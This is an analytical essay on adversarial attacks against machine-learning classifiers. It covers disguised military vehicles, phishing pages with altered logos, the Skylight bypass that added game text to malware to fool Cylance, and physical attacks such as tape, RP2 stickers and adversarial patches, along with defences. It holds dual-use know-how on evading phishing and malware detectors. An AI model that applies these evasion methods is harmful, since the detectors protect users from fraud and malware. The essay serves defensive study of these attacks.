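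The other side can then change the disguise. Moore warned that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. Suppose one army repaints its trucks every 60 days and the other needs 15 days to retrain its detectors. If each new pattern works until retraining is finished, the trucks are protected 25% of the time. If retraining takes more than 60 days, they are always protected. Lowd and Meek's defence against spammers also depended on how quickly each side could adapt.

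This calculation assumes that learning one pattern does not help with the next. The black bars suggest that it can, and developers could train on many invented patterns before meeting any of them. But specialising in one disguise may weaken a detector against others. Qwen could not draw multi-spectral camouflage convincingly until Stein and colleagues trained it further, using only 14 real photographs of it. When pictures from the specially trained versions of Qwen made up half of the detector's training data, its score on multi-spectral camouflage rose to 79.8. Its score on all camouflage was 64.9, five points lower than when the artificial pictures came from the standard version of Qwen and made up a smaller share of the training data.

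Retraining can also cause false alarms. Marijan warned that a detector trained too aggressively on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Even a low error rate could matter, because there may be far more civilian vehicles than targets. If a drone passed 1,000 civilian vehicles for every striped army truck, and the detector mistook 0.1% of the civilian vehicles for striped army trucks, it would misidentify an average of one civilian vehicle for every real target.

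The problem is worse when a disguise copies something ordinary. *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a report from the Ukrainian partisan movement Atesh that Russian forces were making army vehicles look like civilian ones. The disguise seems intended to fool reconnaissance in general, including human observers. Stripes make a truck easy to recognise once the detector has learned them, but a convincing civilian disguise leaves little to learn. Unless some visible difference remains, a detector that reports more of the disguised trucks will also report more civilian trucks.

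## Altered logos on phishing pages and text added to malware

An attacker targeting software that checks web pages or files controls every pixel or byte the model receives, whereas tyres and paint have to work at whatever distance and in whatever light a camera takes the picture. Most of the changes found in real attacks still look hand-made, even though this control should suit finely computed ones.

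Criminals build phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website so that visitors type in their passwords. Security companies use image classifiers to find these pages, so a criminal has to alter the page so that the classifier labels it legitimate but visitors still believe it belongs to the company.

### A hundred pages from July 2022

The phishing incident in ATLAS involved a commercial detector, which Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe in detail in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six, so they asked a cybersecurity company whether it came across adversarial examples in its daily work.

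The company's product combined several image classifiers, including one that matched logos to companies and another that looked for password forms. Together they produced a score for how likely a page was to be phishing. The product used the score to block or allow the page, and sent pages with inconclusive scores to human analysts.

In July 2022 the product checked hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these before stopping, when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data, such as pages with a company's new logo.

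The most common changes in the 100 pages were altered lettering in the company's name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, 13 had no logo and 11 had a stretched logo. Some pages combined several changes. Blurring, cropping and stretching make it harder for software to read the name in a logo, and phishers had used such tricks for decades. One page asked for a "Passwrd", presumably to get past a search for the correct spelling.

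According to MITRE's record of the incident, the altered logos got past one image classifier, but other parts of the product still flagged the pages. Some later accounts make the failure sound worse. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the roughly 9,000 uncertain cases as false negatives, meaning phishing pages that the detector missed. Apruzzese and colleagues say only that the product was unsure about them. The incident is good evidence that criminals alter logos and that this can defeat a classifier, but it doesn't show how many altered pages reached a victim.

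### Whether visitors notice

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such pages still deceive people. They showed 235 participants legitimate pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages, and another 235 legitimate pages mixed with altered phishing pages. Each person judged 15 screenshots. Some of the altered pages came from the 100 found in 2022, and the researchers made the rest.

Participants recognised the real altered pages as phishing more often than the ordinary phishing pages. Among the changes made in the laboratory, they noticed typing errors most and tended to overlook a new background, although it changed far more of the picture. A criminal who considers only the size of a change could therefore pick one that people easily notice.

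The comparison between real altered pages and ordinary ones is only approximate. The ordinary pages came from a collection published in 2018, while the altered ones dated from 2022 and imitated fewer brands, so differences other than the alterations may have made the altered pages easier to spot. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, and people who are not expecting it would probably miss more of these pages.

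Altering a phishing page to evade a detector can help the criminal even if it makes the page less convincing to people. Suppose an ordinary page has a 5% chance of getting past the detector and then fools 40% of its visitors. Its chance of deceiving an intended victim is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. If an altered version gets past the detector half the time but fools only 25% of visitors, the chance is 0.50 × 0.25 = 12.5%. The criminal gains whenever the chance of getting past the detector rises by a larger factor than the share of visitors fooled falls.

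### Seven detectors and 451,514 phishing pages

The 2022 incident involved one product and 100 pages. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven published detectors on 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands. They collected the pages from web addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023, then removed error pages and limited the number of near-identical pages.

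Most of the detectors look for logos. A typical one finds the logo on a page, turns it into a list of numbers and compares this with the lists for genuine logos. If the similarity to the closest match is at least a threshold τ, the detector assigns the page to that brand. It then reports phishing if the web address doesn't belong to the brand.

The detector easily catches a perfect copy of a logo, but a poor copy may fall below τ, and then the detector never checks the address. The criminal therefore wants a logo that a person still recognises but the model does not.

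For the six detectors tested on the full collection, the results were as follows. Known brands are those that the researchers had included when they retrained the detectors:

| Detector | What it compares | Phishing found, known brands | Phishing found, all brands | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | Logos | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
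| PhishIntention | Logos, plus a check for password forms | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| PhishZoo | Logos with the whole page | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole pages | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Whole pages | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo's high detection rate is meaningless because it flagged nearly everything. The seventh detector, DynaPhish, searches the web to identify brands, so running it on the full collection would have taken too many resources. It detected 22.0% of a sample of 4,190 pages.

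### What the missed pages looked like

To find out why the detectors failed, Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each detector except DynaPhish. Of the pages missed by the four detectors that use logos, about 60% had a visible change, such as a missing logo, and about 40% had a logo that looked much like the genuine one.

The most common visible differences on the pages that Phishpedia missed were an outdated logo (19.4%), a changed logo background (15.7%), no logo (8.8%) and different colours (5.8%). Involution, by contrast, failed most often because extra text on the page (15.3%) made the logo harder to locate. On one page, the criminal had written "FACEBOOK" in capitals and in a different font.

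The researchers call these differences evasion strategies, but a page's appearance does not show why someone made it that way. A criminal may use an outdated logo only because they copied an old phishing page. The defenders' reference list of logos can also be out of date. When the researchers added 103 images, mostly newer versions, to a list of 3,064, Phishpedia's detection rate for known brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%, so at least some of the missed pages had got through without any clever alteration.

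### Visible changes and computed ones

Ji and colleagues then altered genuine logos from 110 brands themselves. They made 13 kinds of visible change and used five methods to compute subtler ones, then put the logos back on the pages. For Phishpedia, they paired the pages with false web addresses that resembled the real ones:

| Change to the logo | Pages that Phishpedia detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
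| Removed | 11.4% |
| Different colours | 17.9% |
| Blurred | 32.2% |
| Different font | 34.7% |
| Capitals swapped with small letters | 35.6% |
| Resized | 60.6% |
| Rotated | 65.9% |
| Average for all visible changes | 53.0% |
| Average for all computed changes | 58.7% |
| Most effective computed method | 52.7% |

Visible changes were about as effective on average as computed ones, but their average includes thousands of rotated and resized logos that Phishpedia handled well and a criminal would not use. Anyone who tried a few visible changes by hand and kept the best would do far better than with any of the five computed methods.

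However, the researchers developed the computed changes on one model and tested them on others, so the changes worked only if they transferred. Someone with white-box access to Phishpedia could probably compute a much more effective change. The experiment is a fair comparison for a criminal who knows little about the detector, but it doesn't show how effective computed changes can be.

The computed changes also keep the logo looking normal, an advantage that the detection rates don't measure. A visitor may well distrust a login page with no logo. The researchers checked 500 of their altered images themselves but did not test them on visitors.

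### Text that made malware look harmless

Attackers can add text to malware without victims noticing, because victims don't read the text inside a program file. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding text from a computer game to malicious programs could make CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance, classify them as safe. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how the researchers came to suspect that this would work.

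The product ran on the customer's own computer and gave each file a score between −1000, for the most malicious, and +1000, for the most harmless. The researchers reverse-engineered it and found that it described every file with 7,000 numbers, or features. It then calculated the score in three stages, which can be written as

s = g(C g(B g(Ax))),

where x is the list of features, A, B and C are tables of numbers set by training, and g is a function that keeps values within a fixed range. The first two stages each produce 256 numbers, and the last produces one, which the product multiplies by 1,000.

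Many features describe a program's structure and are hard to change without breaking the program. Others depend only on whether the file contains certain text. Adding text is easy and need not affect what the program does, so the researchers looked for text that the model associated with harmless files.

The product had a second mechanism, which could overrule the model's score for files that closely resembled any program on a short list of known programs. One of these was a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the antivirus had once wrongly blocked the game, and that Cylance had later retrained the model to accept it. If so, the model might now treat text from the game as a strong sign that a file was safe. When they added such text to a known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to 999.

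The researchers' explanation of how the bias arose is speculation, but the prediction they drew from it was right. Their attack resembles the way spammers added harmless words to junk email, except that the researchers had better evidence for their guess. They had complete white-box access and could have computed gradients from the three tables, but they didn't need to because they could tell where to look from one entry in a list.

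### Four estimates of the success rate

Skylight then tested the method on ten of the most common malicious programs of the time, and the product accepted all ten. In a larger test, it accepted 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%). CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported rate at about 85%, and Loeb's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (2019) gives 84%. Cylance told CERT that the method had worked in 50% of its internal tests.

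The three higher figures probably all describe Skylight's experiments. If the 384 files were typical of malware, sampling error would put the true rate between about 85% and 91%. Chance cannot explain a drop to 50%. Cylance may have used different files, a different version of the product or a stricter definition of success, but it did not publish the details. CERT, which coordinates reports of software weaknesses, considered the difference unimportant in practice because an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

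### Cylance's reply

The company at first confirmed that attackers could get past its anti-malware component. Three days after Skylight's announcement, BlackBerry (2019) added that this was "not a universal bypass" and worked only in certain circumstances. The product also had other protections, such as controls on memory and scripts, but Skylight reported that nothing had stopped the altered malware it ran on machines protected by Cylance. Skylight did not say how it had set up the other protections, so the two accounts may describe different configurations.

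Cylance added checks for tampered features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT expected these changes to stop the published text from fooling the model and to make similar attacks harder. It did not expect the underlying weakness to be easy to fix, since the remaining features were almost certainly enough for attackers to exploit.

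Cylance then asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to try the original method and some others on the updated product. On 6 September, BlackBerry announced in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that the product had caught every altered file, but did not say how many there were. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that the method still worked on Cylance's home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. SE Labs had tested the business edition, so both statements could be true.

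Loeb criticised Skylight for publishing before telling Cylance, which gave criminals the idea before customers had a fix. Skylight initially withheld the game's name and the text, but later released both while, by Skylight's own account, the home edition was still vulnerable.

### When several models help

ATLAS lists ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, as a defence against altered inputs. This defence largely worked in the 2022 phishing incident, where one classifier failed to recognise the altered logos but other parts of the product still flagged the pages as suspicious. Cylance also used an ensemble, but the added text still fooled it.

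Using several models helps less when they fail on the same inputs. If an alteration fools each of three models half the time and their failures are independent, it fools all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If the models rely on the same feature and so fail together, it fools all three 50% of the time.

An ensemble of phishing detectors needs models that rely on different features of a page. After Ji and colleagues removed the logos from phishing pages, PhishIntention detected 0.8% of the pages, Involution 2.7% and Phishpedia 11.4%. Even if no two of them had detected the same page, the three together would have caught less than 15%. EMD, which compares whole pages, flagged 49% of the pages without logos and 50% of the unaltered ones.

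Adding a different kind of model can also add false alarms. Phishpedia flagged 16.2% of legitimate pages and EMD flagged 26.4%. If a product blocked every page that either flagged, and their errors were independent, it would block about 38% of legitimate pages. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would have to fool only one of them.

An ensemble might work better if it included a detector that reads the name in the logo. PhishIntention, which uses text recognition as well as appearance, gave one disguised Facebook logo a similarity of 0.92. Phishpedia gave the same logo 0.78, below the threshold of 0.83 that both detectors use. Ji and colleagues recommend text recognition, along with training on altered logos. Text recognition would not help with pages that have no company name, which was the case for 16 of the 100 pages from 2022.

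Companies can also combine checks that don't involve images. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook looked for signs of automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, before it judged the content of a post. Trial and error is much harder against such a system, because a spammer whose post disappeared could not tell whether the altered content or one of the other checks was the reason.

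An extra model helps less if attackers already know how to fool it. A phishing page has to get past two classifiers in Google's detector, but Miao and colleagues (2023) found that an evasion technique developed for an older version still worked on one of them.

### When limits on queries help

ATLAS also recommends limiting how many queries a user can send to a model. This slows black-box optimisation and gives the owner time to notice the attack. It helps much less against a person who starts with a good guess and so needs few queries.

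In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analyse, contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same to a visitor but got past seven detectors. The detectors returned a probability for each page, and fewer queries meant a better ranking. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The fourth team had apparently automated its search, while the first and third relied on their knowledge of web pages.

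If the detectors had allowed ten queries a day, the winners could have finished in 32 days, within the six weeks of the contest. The team with 9,982 queries would have needed more than two and a half years. The winners had planned to compute their attack on surrogates, which would have taken many queries to build, but abandoned the plan when they saw how few queries the leading team had used. A limit on queries can therefore fail to stop attackers and instead push them from computing changes towards making them by hand.

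Changing inputs by hand takes time. The winning pair made their final submission on day 42, while the third-place entrant, who worked alone, made theirs on day 12. These dates don't measure hours of work, and the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, the dates show why an attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of effort.

In the two main cases, a limit on the number of tests would have changed little. Skylight scored files on its own computer, where Cylance could not count the tests. The phishing product gave criminals no direct answer. To test a page, they would have had to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. Criminals still altered their logos, presumably because a guess based on old tricks takes almost no effort.

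### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The title of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues makes a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They found simple changes in 100 phishing pages, few relevant reports in the incident database, and little concern about computed attacks among security companies. They concluded that attackers would sensibly prefer methods that work and take little effort. But when they raised the question in a 2023 talk, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)". They wrote that they could not be certain because it is rarely possible to tell from a finished picture how someone made it.

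The researchers examined only pages that the product was unsure about, so they would miss any computed change that made the product confident a page was legitimate. Suppose criminals put up 1,000 pages altered by hand and 100 with computed changes. If the product is unsure about 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, the researchers see 100 hand-altered pages and one page with computed changes. Computed changes then seem to account for about 1% of the attacks, when the real share is about 9%.

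The reviewers also selected pages by eye, so they might have missed faint computed patterns. Incident databases have a similar bias, since victims can report only the attacks they notice. The 100 pages show that attackers use simple changes, but not how rarely they use other methods.

Ji and colleagues, however, suggest that attackers may be adjusting logos to stay just below Phishpedia's similarity threshold while still convincing visitors. Among the pages that Phishpedia missed, 206 had a logo that looked genuine and that the detector had located correctly. For 190 of these, the similarity was between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83.

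This is weak evidence of computation, because any missed logo must score below the threshold and the range from 0.6 to 0.83 is wide. The researchers also compared each logo's structure with that of a genuine one, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. All 206 scored below 0.7, whereas an exact copy with a faint computed pattern would usually score higher. Ordinary differences in size, cropping or version could explain the low scores. This comparison is also inconclusive, because the researchers had to guess which genuine logo each criminal had copied.

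Attackers who never compute gradients may still be using black-box optimisation rather than working by hand. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, alongside one who uses gradients. The fourth team in the phishing competition showed that an automated search could succeed. The evidence from real attacks is stronger for the claim that simple changes are common than for any claim about how attackers find them.

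*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It gives good reasons, such as the attacker's lack of access to the model, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim about real attacks and does not add a new count.

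Nobody appears to have published evidence that AI tools have changed attackers' methods since 2022, though they plausibly could. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that optimising an adversarial example "is not the expensive part". In Berlin's view, the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark. AI coding tools can now do much of that kind of engineering, and they could also help someone reverse-engineer a product as Skylight did.

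The same AI tools also make simple changes easier. A criminal could ask for hundreds of versions of a login page, each with a slightly different logo, and put them all online. If a detector misses one in ten, the criminal has dozens of pages that get past it without knowing anything about the model. Computing gradients would still require the model or a good surrogate, and AI tools cannot supply either if the model runs only on a security company's servers and returns no scores.

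## Why hand-made changes can survive the camera

An attacker can't control the distance, angle or lighting when a camera turns a road sign into pixels. This step often erases finely computed changes, but a strip of tape may survive it.

### From the object to the pixels

Suppose a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree field of view, or 25.6 pixels per degree. A small object of width w that faces the camera at distance D covers about

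n = 25.6 × (180 / π) × (w / D)

pixels from side to side:

| Object | At 10 m | At 20 m | At 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, 76 cm wide | 111 | 56 | 28 |
| Strip, 5 cm wide | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Square, 1 cm wide | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Dot, 1 mm wide | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

At 20 metres, each pixel covers a patch of the sign about 1.4 cm wide and records roughly the average light from it. A black strip that fills a pixel still looks black. If a sticker instead consists of random black and white dots 2 mm wide, about 46 dots fall within each pixel, and the typical variation from pixel to pixel is 1/√46, or 15%, of the variation between the dots. At 40 metres it is about 7%, and the sticker looks almost plain grey.

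A steep angle has a similar effect, since a vertical strip seen from 60 degrees to one side looks half as wide. Blur spreads light into neighbouring pixels and removes more fine detail. If the software then shrinks the picture to half its width, the strip at 20 metres covers 1.8 pixels instead of 3.7. A sign classifier may instead crop the sign and enlarge it, but this does not restore detail the camera never recorded.

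Dimmer light can reduce the contrast in a camera image. Suppose black tape differs from white paint by 200 of 255 brightness levels, and a faint computed pattern differs from the paint by 8. If the light halves and the camera does not compensate, the differences fall to 100 and 4. Random sensor noise of five levels would then hide the pattern, but not the tape, in any single pixel. A network that combines many pixels might still respond to the pattern. Software can also change contrast, as in the car that Tencent Keen Security Lab studied, where a program compressed the brightness range of each frame before the neural network received it.

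### Printed noise and a phone camera

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how well faint computed changes survive being photographed. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool the Inception v3 classifier, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone.

They compared three white-box methods. The "fast" method takes one step,

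x + ε · sign(∇J),

where J measures the classifier's error and ε is the most that any number in the picture may change. Every number moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the error. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the answer that the classifier considered least likely for the original picture.

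With ε set to 16 of 255 levels, the results on randomly chosen pictures were as follows:

| Method | Correct answers, altered file | Correct answers, photograph of the print | Successful attacks undone by printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The method that did best on the original files did worst on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this is because the iterative methods rely on subtler patterns that need the exact values of many pixels to fit together. Smaller changes also survived less often. With ε set to 2, printing and photographing undid between 61% and 82% of the attacks.

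Attacks that fooled the classifier with high confidence on screen did not necessarily survive being printed and photographed. The researchers repeated the test with pictures that the classifier had got wrong with at least 80% confidence. Printing and photographing undid only 5.1% of the fast attacks in this group but 87.5% of the least-likely-class attacks, a higher share than for the same kind of attack on randomly chosen pictures.

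To find out which part of the process undid the attacks, the researchers also edited the altered files directly. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks by the first two methods and fewer than 20% of those by the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks. This suggests that losing fine detail weakened the attacks more than changes in lighting did.

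The test conditions were easier than those on a road. The researchers photographed the pages almost straight on, in normal indoor light, and a program cropped each picture precisely. Each rate in the last column comes from only about 50 to 80 pictures, though the gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is too wide to be chance. The experiment shows that cruder computed changes survived better than finer ones. But even the fast method changes every pixel faintly, so the result is only indirect evidence about tape.

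### Speckle and texture on a television

Tencent Keen Security Lab's wiper experiment compared a fine pattern with a coarse one on a real car, a Tesla with no separate rain sensor. Instead, a network examined pictures from a wide-angle camera behind the windscreen and returned a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the glass was to be wet.

The researchers first fed altered pictures directly into the network. Using particle swarm optimisation, the search method that Jing and colleagues later used for road markings, they raised one picture's score from 0.01 to 0.82 with changes that a person could hardly see. They could not reproduce these changes outside the car, because the altered pixels were spread all over the picture. Confining the changes to a patch still gave a score high enough to start the wipers, but the researchers could not reproduce the patch's exact shape and brightness either.

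They therefore put a television in front of the car and tested pictures through the car's own camera. They began with salt-and-pepper noise, which is isolated black and white dots, and also tried a coloured version. The score hardly rose. They suspected that the camera could not capture such small dots, which is plausible because it covered 120 degrees. If its image was 1,280 pixels wide, it had only about 11 pixels per degree, less than half as many as the camera in the earlier example.

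Next, the researchers tried Worley noise, a computer-generated texture of rounded cells that can look like stone or water. They used an optimisation algorithm to adjust the texture, and the resulting image had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

The coarser pattern may have worked because the camera could capture it, because it looked like water, or both. Enlarging the black and white dots until each covered several camera pixels would help tell the two explanations apart. If large dots still failed, the resemblance to water probably mattered. The researchers do not report this test or say how many times they tried each pattern.

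### Averaging over many conditions

Attackers who compute their changes can allow for the camera in advance. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, the method behind the error-tolerant lines that people copied with a marker pen. Let x be the original picture or object, x′ the altered one and t the wrong answer that the attacker wants. A transformation g, such as a rotation or a change of light, turns x′ into what the model receives. The algorithm looks for the x′ that maximises

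E[log P(t | g(x′))] − λ E[d(g(x′), g(x))],

where E is the average over transformations drawn at random from a chosen range.

The first term rewards changes that produce the wrong answer across the whole range of conditions. The logarithm heavily penalises a change that fails completely under some of them. If the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.999 in half the conditions and 0.001 in the rest, the average probability is 0.5, but the average logarithm is −3.45. A steady probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, so it scores higher.

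In the second term, d measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. A large λ keeps the change faint, while lowering it lets the algorithm make a more visible change that works in more conditions.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 pictures, with random changes in size, rotation, position, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the intended wrong answer under 96.4% of these random conditions. For computer models of solid objects, shown from any side, the figure was 83.4%. They then 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and tested the classifier on 100 photographs of each. It labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59%.

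Fooling the model under more varied conditions required larger changes. The average colour difference was about 100 times greater for the solid objects than for the flat pictures. The method is also not guaranteed to work outside the range of conditions chosen in advance. For the printed objects, the algorithm simulated only a narrow range of camera distances, so the results do not show that the model would mistake the turtle for a rifle from across a street.

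### How RP2 makes stickers that last

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to road signs. Their method, RP2, was one of the three that later did so badly on production cars. It looks for the sticker colours δ that minimise

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)].

The mask M confines the change to chosen areas of the sign, because an attacker cannot repaint the background. The first term keeps the change small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average of J over different conditions, and J is large unless the classifier gives the wrong answer t. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, and Tᵢ moves and turns the stickers to match it. Many of the pictures were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, since simulated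 changes may miss some physical effects.

To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first ran the algorithm on the whole sign, favouring changes that used few pixels. They then placed the mask over the areas that changed most and computed the colours again.

They tested two classifiers that they had trained themselves, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for mostly German ones. The target was a speed limit sign in every case:

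| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed camera positions | Video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in the shape of graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The camera stood in 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres from the sign, with steep angles only at the shortest distances. Some successes were narrow. From one steep angle, LISA-CNN assigned 37% confidence to "speed limit 45" and 31% to "stop".

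The researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped every picture by hand, so the classifiers did not have to find the sign. With less precise cropping, the average rate for the black and white stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how later work adapted the method of averaging over conditions for detectors, which must find the object themselves.

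The most successful stickers were plain black and white blocks, which look much more like McAfee's tape than like the faint noise that Kurakin and colleagues printed. The researchers chose the mask's shape, so the algorithm only partly determined this appearance. Still, the stickers show how visible a change can become when it has to survive different distances and angles.

### Why a crude change can meet the same goal

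Tape applied by hand can do well on the first term of the formula by Athalye and colleagues, even though the person applying it calculates no averages. A sign reader must recognise an 8 from near and far, in sun and in shade, so its developers train it on pictures taken in many conditions. As a result, it responds to the shape of an 8 fairly consistently. If tape makes a 3 look enough like an 8, the reader should make that mistake fairly consistently too. The squares on the road could work for the same reason, since Tesla's network had to recognise worn lines in many conditions.

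Faint computed noise lacks this advantage because it exploits responses that no developer tried to make stable, so an algorithm has to search for a version that survives the camera. A person working by hand also does not try to make the change invisible, which amounts to setting λ close to zero. The change only has to look harmless, like dirt or ordinary graffiti.

Losing detail can even help a crude change. It may have hidden the small gaps in the taped 3, for example. But the camera also captures the rest of the sign, so a mark can reach the model intact and still have no effect because the model relies on something else. Making the mark larger may only hide more of the sign.

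This argument is an inference from how developers train models. It explains why a good guess may keep working in different conditions, but it doesn't show that most guesses are good.

### A toaster and a computed patch

If familiar features are so effective, a picture of a real object should make a good patch. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Patch* by trying to make ImageNet classifiers label pictures as "toaster". They computed round patches, some of them on five classifiers at once, and used a photograph of a real toaster as a control. For each patch size, they pasted each patch at random positions into 400 pictures.

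The computed patches did far better than the real toaster at the same size. Brown and colleagues explain that the classifier has to give one answer even when a photograph shows several things, so it learns to pick out the most prominent object. An algorithm can make a patch that looks more like a toaster to the classifier than any real toaster does.

*Adversarial Patch* tested only one target class, toaster, and a different photograph of a toaster might have worked better. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) repeated the comparison with ten randomly chosen classes, and computed stickers again worked better than a large picture of the target class.

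Both results show that a computed patch can have a much larger effect than a hand-made one of the same area, at least when the attacker has the model or similar ones. Both comparisons used patches pasted into digital pictures, so neither tested which kind loses more of its effect in front of a camera.

The computed toaster patch did work when printed. A classifier labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% confidence after the researchers put the patch beside the banana. A phone app that they had not used to compute the patch was harder to fool, and the patch had to fill a large part of the picture to fool it. Like the tape, the patch was large and strongly coloured, and it did not depend on exact pixel values. Whether a change survives the camera therefore depends more on how coarse and strong it is than on whether a person or an algorithm designed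 it.

### Shortcuts that a person can find

Showing a model a real toaster is an obvious way to suggest "toaster", but models often rely on less obvious features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change.

In a simple example, researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places, it did no better than guessing. An attacker who knew this could fool the network by moving a star.

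Geirhos and colleagues collect similar cases from real data. A classifier may recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, because most cows in its training pictures were on grass. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had partly learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Classifiers also rely heavily on texture, and have labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

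Some of these shortcuts suit an attacker with simple tools because they rely on large or high-contrast features, such as grass or a metal token, that survive blur and resizing. A visible change to such a feature can alter the model's answer without confusing a person, who pays little attention to the background.

Some shortcuts are no use to someone working by hand. Geirhos and colleagues count faint patterns that people can barely see as shortcuts, and they describe computed adversarial examples as partly a result of shortcut learning, so their theory covers fine noise as well as crude marks. The camera removes many of the fine shortcuts, and people can guess only some of the coarse ones. For example, someone who expects a model to rely on shape may redraw an object's outline and find that the model's answer stays the same because the texture has not changed.

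Shortcut learning can explain almost any success or failure after the fact, so it is weak evidence in any particular case. To show that tape works by making a 3 look like an 8, a researcher would have to test the same amount of tape elsewhere on the sign, and also test a 3 altered to look like an 8 without tape.

### Why training on tiny changes may not help

Adversarial training is a common defence against computed perturbations. During training, an algorithm repeatedly looks for the small change that most confuses the model, and the model then learns the right answer for the altered picture. Formally, developers choose the model's parameters θ to minimise

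E[max L(f(x + δ; θ), y)], with every number in δ between −ε and ε,

where L measures the model's error and the average covers the training pictures.

The limit ε determines which changes the model learns to resist. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with ε set to 8, training may change each of the 150,528 numbers by up to 8 levels, a total of about 1.2 million levels. A black strip of 40 by 8 pixels on a white area changes 960 numbers by 200 levels each, a total of only 192,000. But each of these changes is 25 times the limit, so training never includes anything like the strip.

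Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether adversarial training also protects against larger changes. They attacked a face-recognition network with patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of the picture, and a sign classifier with stickers on 40 stop signs. Against strong attacks, the best adversarially trained models got fewer than 40% of the faces and fewer than 50% of the signs right. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures of faces by about 20 percentage points, to below 70%.

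They also tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the model's most common answer. It kept accuracy slightly above 60% on the stop signs, but accuracy on the faces fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

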